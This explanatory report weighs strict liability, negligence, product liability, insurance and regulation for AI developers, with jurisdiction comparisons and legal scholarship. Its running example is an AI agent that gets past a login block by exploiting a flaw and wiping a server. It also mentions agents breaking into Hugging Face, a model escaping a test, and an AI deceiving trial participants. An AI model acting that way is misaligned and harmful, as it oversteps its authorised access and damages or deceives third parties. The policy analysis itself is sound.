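# Strict rules and liability for AI developers: effects on safety and competitiveness

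## What makes the rules for AI developers strict?

AI developers are companies that supply others with AI models they have trained or AI systems they have built. Governments can press these companies to take more care by setting safety rules, fining those that break them, and letting injured people sue. Supporters expect this pressure to make AI safer. Opponents expect it to push investment and products abroad, and those in Washington usually have China in mind. Both predictions depend on how strict the rules are, and a regime can be strict in one respect and lax in another. For example, the European Union can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of euros for breaking its AI law, but that law gives injured people no right to damages.

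### Three tools and three standards of liability

Suppose a retailer sets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to collect competitors' prices from the web. When a login page blocks it, the agent finds a security flaw, breaks in and wipes part of the server's disk. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work. The developer trained the model inside the agent. The server's owner has no contract with either of them. A similar break-in happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

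A safety rule is a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs. It might require a developer to test whether its AI agent breaks into other people's systems and to report any break-ins. A developer that skips the tests breaches the rule even if the agent never breaks into anything. Fines for a breach go to the state, so they don't pay for repairs to a server the agent damages. Liability is the duty to compensate people one has harmed, and the server's owner can enforce it in court. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) correctly treats fines and damages as two ways of making companies bear the cost of AI harms, but a careless developer can be fined for a breach that harms nobody, while it owes damages only if its agent harms someone.

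Whether the owner wins depends on the standard of liability. Under negligence, the owner has to show that the developer took less than reasonable care, perhaps by releasing the agent after it had already broken into other machines in testing. Nobody can yet say with much confidence what reasonable care means here, because there are few precedents on how careful developers of AI agents have to be (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). The Duke law scholar Keith Porcaro warned that judges and juries might have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide. His *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) argues for a different standard.

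Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. The person harmed still has to prove that the AI agent caused the damage, but evidence of safety testing is no defence. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger, whose keeper is liable in many jurisdictions for anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the keeper took. US courts also apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful. Porcaro thinks advanced AI belongs in that class, but concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage rather than stolen data or lost money, which makes a wiped disk hard to classify.

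Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. The claimant has to prove a defect but not carelessness, and the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that has drafted model bills, considers proving a defect a significant hurdle. In US disputes over a product's design, courts often compare the product with a feasible safer alternative, which can make the argument a lot like one about negligence. Courts also have to accept that an AI system is a product, and some have started to. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which the court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed. *AI as a Product* also notes the difficulty that an AI system can change after release, so it may have no fixed design to examine.

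None of these standards determines how the developer and the retailer should divide liability. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do. The Future of Life Institute's two model bills divide liability differently. The strict liability bill covers catastrophic harm and exempts deployers. Every frontier developer (one whose models are among the most capable of their time) in the chain would be liable to the victim for the whole sum, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. A developer of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release. Under the product liability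 bill, deployers and distributors can also be liable.

### Five measures of stringency

How strict a regime is depends on at least five things. The first is the duties it imposes, which can range from publishing a document to getting permission before release. The second is which companies, models and uses those duties cover. The other three are the maximum penalty, the chance that an authority will enforce the rules, and whether private parties can sue.

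The expected penalty, which is the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is a better guide to how strict a rule is than the maximum penalty alone, though the maximum attracts the most attention. A fine of €600 million with a 1% chance of enforcement has an expected cost of €6 million, while a fine of €20 million with a 50% chance has an expected cost of €10 million. A company that compares expected costs would therefore find the regime with the €20 million maximum stricter.

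Strictness also depends on whether the rules are legally binding. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a binding law and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it. Their comparison of eight jurisdictions covers the rules on paper as of 15 August 2026 and does not estimate how well they are enforced.

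The EU's AI Act has the broadest set of duties outside China. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Developers of AI for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications and scoring exams, must manage risks and provide for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products, must document their models and do more if a model presents "systemic risk".

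Only the European Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has to find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so even this fine depends on fault. It can also fine developers for refusing a request for information.

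The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to the industry federation Leaseurope. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

The table compares this regime with others as of early December 2026. The entries for Japan and the UK are based mainly on Prabhakar and colleagues' comparison. The entries for California, New York, South Korea and China summarise each place's main AI-specific law and omit general privacy and consumer law except where noted.

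| Regime | Duties and scope | Maximum fine | Enforcement | Can victims sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nine banned practices; duties on general-purpose models; high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | 7% of world turnover or €35 million for banned practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches | Commission powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | No right to damages |
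| EU Product Liability Directive | No duties in advance; covers software and AI systems supplied commercially | None; damages follow the loss | National courts, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Yes, but only natural persons |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents; the largest have the most duties | $1 million per violation | State attorney general, since January 2026 | No, except whistleblowers |
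| New York, RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | State attorney general, from January 2027 | No |
| US federal practice | No comprehensive AI statute; voluntary commitments and a demand to disclose incidents | None specific to AI | Agencies, under general law | Mostly under state law |
| China | Security assessment and registration before launch, for public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Set by general cybersecurity and data laws | Regulators can act before launch | Under general civil law |
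| South Korea | Transparency duties for generative AI; risk management for high-impact uses and the largest models | 30 million won, about $20,000 | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines | Under general civil law |
| Japan | Guidance and information requests | None for private companies | Public disclosure | Under general civil law |
| United Kingdom | No general AI statute; existing regulators cover their own sectors | Set by each sector's law | Sector regulators | Under general law |

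The EU's 7% ceiling on fines for banned practices comes from Article 99 of the AI Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces on its *CHAPTER XII* page.

South Korea shows why one measure of strictness is not enough. It has a comprehensive AI statute, so a count of duties would place it near the EU, but its largest fine would be negligible for a frontier developer. California's law applies to few companies and mainly requires them to publish and report information. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (2026).

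US federal practice is harder to classify. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a set of safety commitments on 29 September 2026 that President Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. Kahn described this as the closest the administration had come to mandating anything from AI companies. Measured by the duties it imposes, the federal regime is light. But the server's owner can still sue in an American court under state law. Damages would depend on the size of the harm, so a large enough accident could cost a developer more than any fine in the table.

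### What the EU's Product Liability Directive covers

Compensation falls under a separate EU law, the Product Liability Directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a revised version into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The revised version will apply to products placed on the market after that date, so systems already on sale by then will stay under the 1985 rules.

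The European Parliament and Council's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Liability does not depend on fault, but a claimant has to show damage, a defect and a causal link between them. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* page, a defect can include a failure to supply software updates or to deal with a security vulnerability.

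An ordinary claimant would find it very hard to prove a defect in a large AI model, but the directive makes this easier. It lets claimants request evidence from the manufacturer, according to a European Parliament summary. It also lightens the burden of proof when a case's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant, according to EUbusiness. Most disputes about how a frontier model behaved could plausibly meet that condition, though courts have yet to apply the rule to one.

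The directive covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover purely economic loss, or privacy violations or discrimination on their own. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

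Under these limits, compensation for the wiped server depends on who owns it and what was on it. A company could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. A private person who kept family photographs on the server could claim the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup exists. A freelancer who uses one laptop for both work and leisure could claim for damage to the laptop, but not for lost files that were partly for work. If the agent copied the files without destroying them, the owner would have to turn to data-protection law. So although the regime is demanding on fault, its scope is narrow, and it would do little for Hugging Face or most other businesses that an AI agent might attack.

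Businesses can still sue under national law, but they usually have to prove fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. The directive dealt only with the burden of proof in fault-based claims and would not have introduced strict liability, according to its recitals (reproduced on the page *EU AI Liability Directive*). The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

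### Liability proposals in the United States and Europe

Even some opponents of new safety rules in Washington support liability. Eastland reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. Their position would keep the current standard of liability, which is uncertain but based mostly on negligence and product law.

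Several members of Congress want to change it. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. By the next day, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley had said it would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means consciously running an unjustified risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. The bill might therefore add less for the server's owner than its tough language suggests, unless it makes suing easier in other ways.

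Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind, Roll Call reported. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, relies on product liability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it classes AI systems as products and creates a federal right to sue over them, which private parties and state and federal attorneys general could use. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October. The act would make it easier for third parties, such as the server's owner, to sue developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

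The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework that would narrow liability by not holding developers responsible for a third party's misuse of their tools. If the retailer in the example had told the agent to break in, the developer could owe nothing. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would instead require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

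Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in a debate on 22 October 2026, after the Commission had dropped an earlier proposal (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the law to cover testing and development as well as finished products, which would include accidents like the one at Hugging Face. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That reply conflates regulation with liability, since a fine under the AI Act compensates nobody, but it reflects a real concern about adding one regime to another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested his own liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks independently.

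### What competitiveness means

The main objection to strict rules is that they make a country less competitive. Competitiveness here means a jurisdiction's ability to attract and keep AI investment, firms, talent and products, and to maintain a technical lead. These are separate measures, and a claim about one is weak evidence about the others.

Private investment in AI is not a reliable measure of a country's technical strength. US private investment reached $109.1 billion in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the UK, according to figures that Prabhakar and colleagues cite. Yet by mid-2026 independent assessments placed the leading Chinese systems only about three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models. Private investment also leaves out state spending, which may explain part of this mismatch.

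The other measures can diverge too. A country can do well on company formation while being far from the technical frontier if its new firms all build on foreign models. A developer can delay a product in a strict jurisdiction but keep its researchers there, which hurts consumers without shrinking the local talent pool. Talent is the hardest of these measures to compare across countries. Sources define AI occupations so differently that Prabhakar and colleagues decline to combine their workforce estimates into a ranking.

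## How could liability make developers more careful?

The argument for liability is that a developer will take more care if it has to pay for the harm its models do. In economists' standard model, the threat of a lawsuit can lead a company to take exactly the right amount of care, but only under conditions that AI developers may not meet. Most of the disagreement about AI liability is over how far developers fall short of those conditions and what to do about it.

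### The accident model

Suppose a developer spends x on care, such as safety testing. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm worth L. The expected cost to society is x + p(x)L, the money spent on care plus the expected harm. The best level of care minimizes this sum. Below that level, an extra dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and above it an extra dollar prevents less.

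Suppose releasing an AI model could cause $1 billion of harm. Without testing, the chance of this is 4%, so the expected harm is $40 million. A basic round of testing costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 2%, which prevents $20 million of expected harm. An extended round costs a further $15 million and cuts the chance to 1.5%, which prevents another $5 million. So only the basic round is worth its cost, even though the extended round would make the model safer.

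Strict liability leads the developer to the same level of care without the court needing to know anything about testing. The developer pays for both the testing and any harm, so its costs match society's and it chooses the level of care that is best for society, as *Liability for accidents* (2008) in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics explains.

Under negligence, the court has to decide how much care is reasonable. If it sets the standard at the basic round, a developer that buys that round spends $10 million and owes nothing for an accident, while one that skips it faces expected damages of $40 million. A developer therefore buys the basic round and has no reason to go further. Negligence produces the same level of care as strict liability, as long as the court sets the standard correctly.

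The standards differ in how much of a risky activity they allow. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Steven Shavell (1980) compared them by counting an activity's benefits as well as its accidents. Even after basic testing, the release in the example carries $20 million of expected harm. Suppose it would earn the developer $25 million before the cost of testing. Under negligence, other people bear the remaining risk, so the developer makes $15 million after paying for testing and goes ahead. Under strict liability, it would face $30 million in testing and expected damages, so it would hold the model back, which is the right decision if nobody else benefits from the release.

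Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that it should also cover dangerous activities that are common. This matters for AI because releasing powerful models is becoming more common.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

In the model, the developer can pay and victims can prove their case. The table shows what happens under strict liability when either of these assumptions fails. Each figure in the last three columns is the cost of testing plus the expected harm or damages.

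| Testing | Chance of harm | Cost to society, or to a developer that always pays in full | Cost to a developer with $300 million to lose | Cost to a rich developer if victims can prove 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $40 million | $12 million | $16 million |
| Basic ($10 million) | 2% | $30 million | $16 million | $18 million |
| Basic and extended ($25 million) | 1.5% | $40 million | $29.5 million | $31 million |

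Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. A developer with $300 million to lose goes bankrupt whether it causes $300 million of harm or $1 billion. Basic testing would cut its expected loss by only $6 million, so it skips both rounds of testing. Basic testing would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $500 million to lose.

A rich developer also skips both rounds of testing if victims can prove their case less than half the time. If they can prove it 40% of the time, for example, basic testing costs the developer $10 million but reduces its expected damages by only $8 million.

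Negligence encourages testing more than strict liability does here, which is perhaps surprising because it is the more lenient standard. A developer that pays for the basic round of testing escapes liability altogether under negligence, instead of only halving it as under strict liability. The developer with $300 million to lose therefore tests, because spending $10 million avoids an expected loss of $12 million. Negligence lowers the threshold for testing to $250 million at stake, or to victims proving their case a quarter of the time.

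Even the richest developers can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, if the possible harm is large enough. This is one reason Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main standard for AI developers. In his example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either accident would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release improves its chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care.

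But negligence also requires victims to prove more. Even after proving carelessness, the owner of the server that the retailer's agent wiped would have to show that the carelessness caused the damage. Basic testing in the example halves the risk, so there is only an even chance that it would have prevented any particular accident. Claimants normally have to show that their account is more likely than not. If a court applied this rule rigidly, the untested model's developer could win every case, and negligence would lose its advantage.

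The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this link will be hard to prove because AI models are opaque, and he counts that difficulty as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when it would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, courts may presume that the injured person would have heeded a warning. It is reasonable to predict that judges might do something similar for AI, but neither frontier developers nor their victims can rely on it yet.

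Even under strict liability, where victims don't have to prove carelessness, they have to identify the model that caused the harm, and some won't be able to. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a person whose bank login has been stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Open-weight models are especially hard to trace, because a developer can log what users do with a model on its own servers but usually has no record of what they do with a downloaded copy.

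### Should liability or safety rules come first?

A safety rule can influence a developer that has too little to lose from being sued. If an authority enforced a law requiring basic testing before release, the developer with $300 million would have to test whether or not anyone could sue it afterwards.

To regulate well, the authority has to know what to require. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, attributed regulation's failure to reduce risk appropriately to the regulator's lack of knowledge. If the authority in the example overestimated the benefit of the extended round and made it compulsory, each developer would spend $15 million to prevent $5 million of harm. Even a rule that suits one developer can be wasteful for another. For a model with a tenth of the risk, the basic round would cost $10 million and prevent only $2 million of harm.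 Liability avoids this problem because each developer can use what it knows about its own models, but it fails when developers can't pay or victims can't sue. There is therefore a good case for using liability and regulation together.

People who accept this still disagree about whether to rely mainly on regulation or liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for liability. He sees the central problem as an externality, meaning a cost that a developer imposes on others and doesn't bear itself. Developers understand their models better than any agency does, and he wants to give them a reason to use that knowledge. He also thinks regulation is good for getting companies to adopt established safety practices but poor for getting them to look for new ones. He believes frontier AI needs new ones because the established practices aren't good enough.

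In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil argues that liability can work even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Legislators who write a testing rule must decide in advance what level of risk justifies its cost, whereas courts award compensation for harm that has already happened. This is an advantage for ordinary accidents, but a much weaker one for catastrophes, because it would be unacceptable to wait for one to settle the disagreement.

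Van der Merwe and his co-authors would probably choose regulation over tort law, the body of law under which people sue for injuries. They see tort law as a way to fill the gap until the United States has proper safety rules, and as a useful supplement after that. Among their reasons are that years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and that most cases settle without creating a precedent. Harms such as election interference may also give no individual a claim for damages.

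They also worry about developers' judgement. The companies most eager to release a powerful model may be those that most underestimate its risks. In the example, a developer that believed its untested model had a 0.4% chance of causing harm, when the true figure was 4%, would expect basic testing to save it about $2 million. It would skip the test even if it could pay every claim in full. A safety rule applies to developers regardless of how they estimate the risk.

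Van der Merwe and colleagues would not rely on regulation alone. Courts can judge new practices case by case while an agency is still updating its rules, and an industry may find it harder to influence many state courts than one regulator. Liability also adds to the cost of breaking a rule, since courts treat a breach as strong evidence of negligence. Complying with the rules doesn't usually protect a company from a negligence claim, so the company still has some reason to do more than they require.

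Weil accepts part of the criticism. He wants legislators to set the liability standard in advance because courts are slow and companies change their behaviour when they expect to pay. To counter developers' overconfidence, he proposes compulsory insurance, since an insurer would judge the risk more cautiously. He concedes that liability can't deal with some indirect harms. If one developer's open-weight release helps its rivals catch up and a third company then rushes out a dangerous model, nobody could plausibly sue the first developer for the result.

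In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was a better place to start than detailed safety rules, which might be premature, partly because highly dangerous AI capabilities hadn't yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and this seems to have moved him towards regulation. He now argues that independent parties need legal power to check whether developers are investigating and reducing their risks before anyone is hurt. One of his reasons is that liability may discourage developers from looking for risks. The problem of harms too large for developers to pay for would also support his conclusion.

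### Strict liability or negligence?

Weil's main objection to negligence liability is that courts ask too narrow a question. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer used well-established safety techniques rather than whether it should have built the model at all.

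In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil applies this to misuse. Suppose OpenAI runs all the standard tests before releasing a model, and someone then bypasses its safeguards and uses it for a huge internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

The accident model supports his related point about new safety methods. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million to invent a safeguard that cuts the remaining 2% risk to 1%, preventing $10 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the research because it would save $10 million in expected damages. Under negligence, it would gain nothing, because a court is unlikely to call it careless for lacking a safeguard that nobody has invented.

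Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. He argues that releasing a model that might behave dangerously can itself be careless, and that a court could find that the developer shouldn't have released it. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also looked for cases in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, but found none. Developers had instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

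This seems right for a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide, because few juries would accept that the developer could have done nothing to prevent it. It is less reassuring for an agent that passes every standard test and then finds a new way to break into a server. The first few lawsuits also provide little evidence about how courts would treat a defence that wasn't raised in them.

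Ramakrishnan's stronger argument concerns benefits that the developer can't charge for. The release in the earlier example would earn $25 million and cost $30 million in testing and expected damages. If it also brought other people $15 million in benefits that they didn't pay for, society would gain $10 million overall. Strict liability would still stop the release, but negligence would allow it. He expects such benefits to be large because general-purpose models have so many uses.

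Shavell and Weil would address this with subsidies, so that developers pay for the harm they cause and the public pays them for benefits they can't capture. Weil regards a discount on liability as a badly targeted subsidy. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy doesn't affect how a developer trains its model to answer particular questions. Suppose users ask about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it would have a reason to make the model refuse too often, however generously the government funded its research. An agency would have to subsidise particular kinds of answer, which it would struggle to do well. How much this matters depends on how large the uncaptured benefits are compared with the uncompensated harms, and neither side estimates that.

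Misuse creates another problem for strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Almost nobody would want the developer to pay for the theft. A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but he doubts that courts could draw the line consistently. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously may clearly count as abnormally dangerous, but the ability to find flaws in complex code is harder to classify because it helps defenders as well as attackers.

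The wiped server is an easier case than most of these because nobody misused the model and society gains nothing from the damage. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make the developer liable in roughly this situation. The server's owner would have to show that the agent's conduct would have been a tort (a wrong that people can sue for) if a human had done the same thing. The owner would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

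### Ball's case for shielding certified developers

The policy analyst Dean Ball doubts that courts should set safety standards for frontier models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he warns that judges and juries with no special expertise could write the first important standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them. Damages for similar harms can vary widely, and lawyers tend to pursue the defendant with the most money. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months in its race with China.

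Ball's main example of a jury's judgement comes from another industry. Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper, developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. The US Environmental Protection Agency considered the product unlikely to cause cancer, but a San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, which fell to $21 million after appeals. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, puts the manufacturer's costs from this and about 154,000 other lawsuits at more than $10 billion. The scientific evidence was more divided than Ball suggests, since the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the active ingredient as probably carcinogenic in 2015. Still, the case shows that a jury can disagree sharply with a regulator, and that a company may have to pay a great deal as a result.

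In the accident model, a jury's mistake can cause waste just as a regulator's can. Suppose juries wrongly treated the extended round of testing as reasonable care. A developer that bought both rounds would spend $25 million and owe nothing. One that bought only the basic round would spend $10 million and face $20 million in expected damages. Developers would therefore buy the extended round, even though it isn't worth its cost. If juries instead treated no testing as reasonable care, developers would do none.

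Ball also objects that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the US compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. This is a serious weakness if liability is meant to compensate people, but less of one if it is meant to deter carelessness, because a developer that loses pays the full award whoever receives it.

Ball's remedy is voluntary certification. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body did its job badly, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose this protection. Ball hopes this threat would stop developers from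 choosing the most lenient certifier.

Ball compares AI with telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because so many harmful acts involve a telephone that the company would be paying for a large share of all crime. He doesn't extend this protection to a model's own misbehaviour. He thinks OpenAI could and likely should face liability if a model escaped from one of its tests and started defrauding people. His liability shield probably wouldn't cover the wiped server either, since the retailer didn't misuse the agent.

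For the harms the shield covers, developers would take as much care as the certifier required. If it required the basic round, the result would be close to a well-run negligence system, but more predictable. The inventor of the $5 million safeguard would again gain nothing from it. Van der Merwe and his co-authors warned that conditional shields reduce the incentive to do more than the standard requires, and could stop safety practices from improving while the field is still young.

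Developers that liability already fails to deter would also tend not to join the certification scheme, unless it brought them other advantages, such as customers. Without such advantages, a developer will pay for certification only if it expects lawsuits to cost more. One with $200 million to lose would face an expected loss of at most $8 million from releasing an untested model, so it wouldn't spend $10 million on testing to get a certificate.

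Ball has also suggested that AI systems could negotiate contracts in which developers and business customers divide the risk in exchange for protection from tort claims. One reader of Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* replied that this leaves out the people who most need tort law. A bystander has no contract with the developer. If a careless developer owes bystanders nothing, they bear losses they could have done little to prevent. Ball's contracts could include compensation for third parties, but the law would have to require it, because neither the developer nor the customer has much reason to offer it.

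### Making developers pay for catastrophes

Ball concedes that liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because the costs are so extreme that managers tend to ignore them. To address this, Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for near misses by adding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an accident shows that something far worse could easily have happened.

In his example, an AI system runs a drug trial and deceives 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. Split among the participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages, on top of compensation.

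Even this might be too little, because the developer would pay the $2 billion only if a near miss came to light. If that happened in one deployment out of ten, its expected payment would be $200 million, and a court would have to award $20 billion to make it bear the whole risk. Few developers could pay that, which is the problem punitive damages were meant to solve.

Weil recognises that the proposal depends on frequent warnings. He calculates that if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a developer could insure. With only ten near misses, they could cover ten times that sum, which may not be enough for the worst risks. An AI system that behaved well until it could do serious damage might give no warning.

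Existing law is another obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation. In the drug trial the multiple would be 200. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil answers that regulators have to make similar estimates before an accident has revealed anything about the system. He is right, but a regulator can revise a bad estimate more easily than a company can recover from a bad verdict.

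Legislators could instead put individuals' money at risk. One option Ramakrishnan lists is to make a developer's officers and directors personally liable for certain catastrophes if the company hadn't hired independent experts to investigate the risk. Their wealth would never cover the damage, but the prospect of losing it might make them more careful than the prospect of the company's bankruptcy does.

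### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance can make a judgment-proof developer take care more like a rich one would. Suppose the law required the developer with $300 million to carry $1 billion of cover. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $40 million for an untested model and $20 million after basic testing. The developer would test its model, because testing would cost $10 million and cut the premium by $20 million.

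This works only if the insurer can tell whether the testing was good. If it charged every developer the same premium, testing would save a developer nothing, and the policy would protect the $300 million that the developer previously stood to lose, so insurance could make developers less careful. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers often act almost as private regulators by charging careless companies more, but that some researchers think this influence is overstated.

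Weil wants the required cover to grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer offered an affordable policy or investors put up enough money in its place. If both refused, the model would in effect be banned. Insurers have withdrawn from risky markets before. According to Ball, uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left American vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care centres and local governments struggling to afford insurance or unable to get it.

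Insurers normally insist on a limit to what they might have to pay, but the losses from the worst AI accidents have no obvious limit. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. In 2024 van der Merwe and his co-authors said there was no public information on whether frontier developers had liability insurance, or how much. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether compulsory insurance would build on an existing market or have to create one.

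The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped nuclear operators' liability and required them to buy insurance up to the cap. Under the resulting system, an operator's own insurance pays first after an accident, and then all reactor operators contribute to a shared fund. The public effectively bears the risk of damage above the cap.

This kind of pooling makes more money available to victims, but doesn't necessarily make anyone more careful. Suppose ten AI developers each promised to contribute $100 million after an accident at any of them. Victims could then recover the full $1 billion. The company that caused the accident would lose only its own $100 million, so basic testing would save it $2 million in expected losses, even less than before. The other nine would each lose $100 million over an accident they didn't cause, so they would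 have a strong reason to insist on testing, if the pool's rules let them enforce it.

Weil thinks Price-Anderson is the wrong model for AI because a cap removes the developer's incentive to prevent the largest harms. He argues that the model makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims and if regulators already know how to make the technology safe. That is true of nuclear plants but not, in his view, of frontier AI. Ball is more open to collective insurance for catastrophic AI risks once people understand them better. Price-Anderson supports Weil's argument about deterrence. But insurers may all refuse to take part without a cap, and victims of a large accident might then recover very little.

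### Making negligence easier to prove

Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard but make negligence easier to prove. Under his malfunction doctrine, a victim who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction but wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

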